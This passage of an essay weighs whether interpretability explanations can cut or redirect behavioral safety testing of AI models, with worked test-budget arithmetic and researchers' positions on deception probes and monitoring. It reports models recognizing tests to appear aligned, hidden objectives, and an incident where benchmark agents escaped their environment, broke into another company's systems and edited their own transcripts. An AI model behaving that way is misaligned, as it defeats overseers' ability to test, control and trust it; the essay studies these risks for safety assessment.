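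Registering predictions in advance takes less work. The researchers would write down what their explanation implies for kinds of request they haven't studied, such as order summaries or family accounts, and someone else would test those predictions. Suppose the researchers start out 50% sure of the explanation, and each prediction would have a 50% chance of being right if the explanation were wrong. Five correct predictions would then make them 97% sure. This works only if wrong explanations would lead to different predictions. Interventions on the group networks seemed to support the coset explanation even where it couldn't be true, so somebody has to think of rival explanations and find requests for which their predictions differ. A public register would also show how many attempts failed, which developers may not like.

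Assessors could also register their values of P. Rushby and colleagues proposed an experiment to test whether confidence that software is fault-free, based on the standards its developers followed, reliably predicts failure-free operation. An equivalent for AI would compare assessors' stated confidence in explained models with how those models performed in use. This would be slow, because 29 explained models in a row would have to prove fault-free to rule out, with 95% confidence, that only 90% of such models are, even if every fault were detected. Strigini and Povyakalo acknowledge that general evidence about how well development methods work is not widely available even for conventional software. They suggest that organizations with good internal records start by using the approach for their own risk assessments.

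Finally, a regulator could require a minimum number of tests whatever the explanation, though no minimum protects against a model that recognizes every test. Requiring 2,785 clean tests keeps the worst-case expected failure probability at or below 1 in 10,000 as long as the evidence justifies a P of at least 0.5, so nobody has to settle whether the right value is 0.9 or 0.99. With a minimum this high, a better explanation can't reduce testing any further, and for slow agent tests that reduction may be most of what the company hoped to gain. A minimum of 1,000 allows a larger reduction, but if only P = 0.5 was justified, the worst-case probability rises to about 1 in 3,600.

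## Should an explanation cut the number of tests or change which tests are run?

If the minimum number of tests is high, even a good explanation can't reduce testing by much, but fewer tests may be the wrong thing to want from an explanation. Evan Hubinger and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, have taken different positions on what evidence from inside a model is good for, but none of them asks for fewer tests.

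### Understanding as an extra requirement

In 2023 Hubinger proposed requiring developers to show that they understand what sort of model they have trained and why training produced it. The requirement would become stricter as models became more capable, and behavioral tests would continue alongside it. Anyone who checks a finished model for deception may be testing a capable model that is trying to pass. A developer who finds a way of training that never produces deception avoids this problem. Hubinger worried that if people equated passing behavioral tests with being safe, developers would have little reason to do this other work.

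One objection, which Hubinger also raised, is that nobody knows how to examine a developer's understanding. Causal scrubbing was one candidate method. It replaces the internal signals that an explanation treats as irrelevant and checks whether the behavior stays the same. But an explanation that treats the whole network as relevant to everything would pass, because nothing would be replaced.

Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) is consistent with his earlier view. It argues that overseeing models' behavior will very likely get harder as they improve, but overseeing their internal reasoning won't necessarily. A more capable model can put on a better act during a test, but it isn't clear that it can better avoid thinking about the test.

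Some evidence now supports the first half of that argument. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The second half is less certain, because training can make internal readings unreliable too.

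### A scan instead of an interrogation

*The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) comes closest to making a case for replacing tests. It compares looking for deceit in a model from the outside to asking people whether they are terrorists. You can learn something from how they answer, but the method is obviously unreliable. Testers also have to find jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) by trial and error, whereas someone who could see inside the model might be able to block them all systematically.

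The long-run aim is a "brain scan" that is very likely to find a wide range of problems in a model. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, and Amodei strongly expected a sophisticated and reliable scan within five to ten years. Even then, developers would use scans the way doctors use an MRI, before and after treatment. Amodei also opposed legally requiring scans at that stage, because it wasn't clear what a law should require of companies.

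This was far off, judging by the essay's figures. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet but thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, so it had found perhaps 3% of them. Suppose an assessor sees a 10% chance that the company's assistant has a concept it uses only for leaking data, and that researchers are as likely to have found that concept as any other. If the researchers look through everything they have found and it isn't there, the assessor's estimate should fall only from 10% to 9.7%.

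In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) criticizes his earlier belief that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He calls it an isolated demand for rigor, because people see the deep flaws in behavioral tests but assume that reading a model's internals has no flaws as deep. Models seem to have a long tail of messy special cases besides their tidy mechanisms, and nobody knows whether ruling out deception would require understanding 90% of the model or 99.99%.

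One commenter answered that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out anything that might be hidden in the rest. Another replied that, as far as they knew, no explanation yet accounted for more than 20–50% of even the tiny part of a model it addressed.

Nanda concludes that neither interpretability nor behavioral testing will be highly reliable on systems far more capable than people, but that interpretability is still worth having as one layer among several, even if it is less accurate than the others, as long as it makes different mistakes. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda described becoming "a big convert to probes", which take little enough compute to run on everything and can trigger a more compute-intensive check.

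Nanda's team has since moved further in this direction. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) says that the team no longer aims to reverse-engineer whole networks, partly because progress had been disappointing. A companion post describes the new aim as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". Researchers would take one bad action and work out whether the model was scheming or confused, instead of trying to prove that a model is aligned. According to the post, interpretability is good at producing insights but weak at being complete or precise, and a high P requires both completeness and precision.

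In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI still defends the goal of full understanding. He argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to get a warning before it fails. His team can now explain some behaviors with about half a dozen parts, whereas the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small needed 26 attention heads. But the team did this in new models it had trained to be easy to interpret, and Gao says every existing technique still scores zero on the strictest measures of an explanation.

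One skeptic in the comments, who likes most of this research, points out that fully answering even one question about a model requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns the answer. This is the coverage problem again, and I doubt anyone will solve it for a large model soon.

According to Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from full understanding as its main goal, towards work that could help safety within about 18 months. Amodei has changed position too, but on a different question. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) describes a September essay in which Amodei called for slowing the most advanced AI development, because AI systems now help to build their successors and because of an incident at OpenAI.

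### Evidence that other people will believe

Suppose a deception probe gives higher readings whenever researchers offer a model a fake chance to escape, but the model never does anything wrong. In *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, Greenblatt (2025) doubts that this would convince enough people to take an expensive step such as withdrawing the model, however well supported the probe was. Greenblatt thinks the evidence probably has to include behavior that many people can understand. Internal tools can still help by finding an input on which the model does something plainly bad.

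The OpenAI incident fits this view. In July 2026, agents running a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research spent six days on site investigating. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) notes that they worked from about 1,300 transcripts, and that the words "activation" and "interpretability" never appear in METR's 91-page report. So the evidence that helped change Amodei's mind came from the agents' behavior, not from a scan of their internals.

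But behavioral records can also mislead. The agents had researched how to edit their own transcripts, and METR found small alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers often read too much into misaligned behavior, partly because they do too few causal interventions. If the company's assistant discloses an address, the transcript may not show whether it ignored the rule or mistook who was asking.

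Several commenters on Greenblatt's post argued that understanding can produce behavioral evidence, because a researcher who really understands a circuit should be able to construct an input that makes the model misbehave. Another pointed out that doctors act on abnormal recordings of brain activity in patients without symptoms, because such recordings have predicted illness before. Greenblatt agreed that a track record would help, but thought building one might take many cases in production models. Later, Greenblatt kept the same position but added a paragraph to the post conceding that internal evidence can support one interpretation of a bad action, as a minor or moderate part of the case.

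Greenblatt's argument is about alarms, but it applies even more to an all-clear, because a probe's clean reading is much weaker evidence than its alarm. A regulator who wouldn't withdraw the assistant based on an internal reading alone has no good reason to waive tests based on one. Unfortunately, the company has more incentive to accept an all-clear, which saves it money, than to act on an alarm, which costs it money.

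### Explanations as directions for testers

Using an explanation to choose which tests to run is compatible with all four positions. Testers can use the explanation to predict where failures should and should not occur, which helps them decide where to look and what result would refute it. Google DeepMind recommends testing explanations this way, for example by finding the smallest change to a prompt that should stop a model from acting deceptively.

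Suppose the explanation is that the assistant compares a record's owner with the person asking. It predicts a refusal whenever the two differ, however the customer phrases the request. It also predicts data leaks where the comparison can't tell people apart, as in a family account where several people share one owner number. If the assistant gives a stranger's address to someone who simply asks for it, the explanation is wrong. If it leaks data within a family account, that result supports the explanation, even though the leak is a failure by the assistant.

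Such directions can save many tests. In the earlier example, 1% of requests came through family accounts, and the assistant disclosed data in 3% of those. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of these disclosures, testers need about 10,000 requests if they sample from all requests at random, but 99 if they sample only from family accounts.

Even an unreliable explanation can help choose tests. If it suggests ten weak spots and only one is real, checking all ten takes 990 tests. The 2026 review *AI Safety at the Frontier* makes a similar recommendation about natural language autoencoders. It warns that they invent specific details, but considers them good enough to generate hypotheses for auditors to check independently. A false lead wastes an afternoon of testing, whereas the same false belief, entered as a high P, could lead the company to release an unsafe assistant.

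Knowledge of a model's internals can also make tests informative again after they have stopped working. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior had dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic then subtracted a pattern associated with that recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%, according to Google DeepMind. The team derived the pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood very little else about what was happening in the model. Anthropic learned much more from its tests this way, though it didn't run fewer of them.

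Results like this need careful interpretation because the intervention may cause some of the bad behavior. Greenblatt similarly warns that with enough optimization, researchers might be able to make any model look misaligned. Tests aimed at weak spots can find a failure, but they aren't a random sample of use, so to estimate how often the failure happens, the company also needs to know how common that kind of request is.

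### Splitting the test budget

An explanation that covers most requests can still reduce the total, if the company moves its tests to the rest. Suppose it covers 95% of requests and justifies P = 0.9 for them, while the other 5% earn only P = 0.1. The assessor treats the two groups as independent, and runs *n*₁ tests on the first and *n*₂ on the second. Using the worst-case formula for each group and weighting by its share of requests,

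expected failure probability ≈ 0.95 × 0.0393/*n*₁ + 0.05 × 1.101/*n*₂

The numbers 0.0393 and 1.101 are the values of the Lambert function for P = 0.9 and P = 0.1. Dividing the tests in proportion to the square roots of the two numerators brings this down to 1 in 10,000 with the fewest tests.

| Plan | Tests on the covered 95% | Tests on the other 5% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation, P = 0.1 for everything, random requests | 10,450 | 550 | 11,000 |
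| Explanation, random requests | 10,830 | 570 | 11,400 |
| Explanation, tests split between the groups | 830 | 1,000 | 1,830 |

If the company tests random requests, the explanation slightly raises the number of tests needed, because the assessor now allows for a separate fault in each group. Most of the doubt concerns the 5% of requests that the explanation doesn't cover, and only one random test in 20 falls there. The explanation reduces the number of tests only if the company changes which tests it runs.

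The split also helps under the stricter standard of 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000. The company then needs about 11,700 tests, including 4,100 on the uncovered requests. The rule of three would require 30,000 tests, and using P = 0.1 for all requests would require 51,400.

### If the 95% is wrong

Suppose the explanation covers only 80% of requests, and the company has wrongly counted another 15% as covered. Those requests should have a P of 0.1, but only about 130 of the 1,830 tests are drawn from that 15%. The worst-case expected failure probability is then about 1 in 730, nearly 14 times the reported figure.

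A smaller mistake is hardly any safer. If the company misjudges just 1% of requests, fewer than ten tests cover them, so testing could miss a much more frequent fault there. The worst case across all requests is still about 1 in 800.

Overestimating coverage is far worse than running the extra tests that lower coverage requires. An assessor who knows that the explanation covers 80% of requests needs about 4,180 tests, including 3,030 on the uncovered requests. That is 2,350 more than before, but still well under half of 11,000. So when the company is unsure whether the explanation covers a kind of request, it should treat that kind as uncovered. It might also use a probe to flag live requests that don't activate the ownership check, and add those to the uncovered group.

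An error in P matters less here than an error in coverage. If P should be 0.5 instead of 0.9 for the covered requests, the worst case is about 1 in 2,700.

The assumption of independence matters too. Suppose the assistant can have a fault in the covered group only if it also has one in the uncovered group. Before testing, there is a 10% chance that it is sound everywhere, an 80% chance that only the uncovered group has a fault, and a 10% chance that both groups do. If clean tests rule out a fault in the uncovered group alone, the other two possibilities become about equally likely, and P in effect falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The worst case rises to about 1 in 3,100. A clean result on the uncovered requests can therefore weaken the case for the covered ones.

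### Which claims deserve which treatment

When a failure is fairly frequent and easy to recognize, the company should usually just test for it. Testing a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes less than an hour in chat, while an interpretability investigation can take weeks. Agents are the exception because each test can take hours. If each run takes four hours and 100 run at once, splitting the budget as above reduces 1,100 tests to about 180, and the time from two days to eight hours. That saving is useful if the explanation already exists, but it wouldn't justify the research needed to produce one.

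Explanations can help most with rare failures. For a target of 1 in a million, the same split reduces the number of tests from 1.1 million to 183,000, which takes two days instead of 13 at one test per second. But coverage also becomes harder to defend, because a kind of request that makes up only 1 in 100,000 requests can make the claim false by itself if the assistant fails on more than a tenth of them. For a target of 1 in a billion, testing would take nearly six years even with the split, so the company would need some other protection, such as a filter outside the model.

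Claims that a model lacks something, such as a hidden objective, are different because no number of tests may be enough to establish them. If a model with a hidden objective recognizes every test, clean results aren't evidence that the objective is absent, and ruling it out by examining the model's internals would require understanding nearly the whole model. Hubinger's proposal to require evidence of understanding in addition to tests fits these claims best. A company that has looked for a hidden objective and found none can fairly say where it looked and what it would probably have caught. If it finds signs of one, it should next build a situation in which the model acts on the objective, since outsiders are most likely to believe that evidence.
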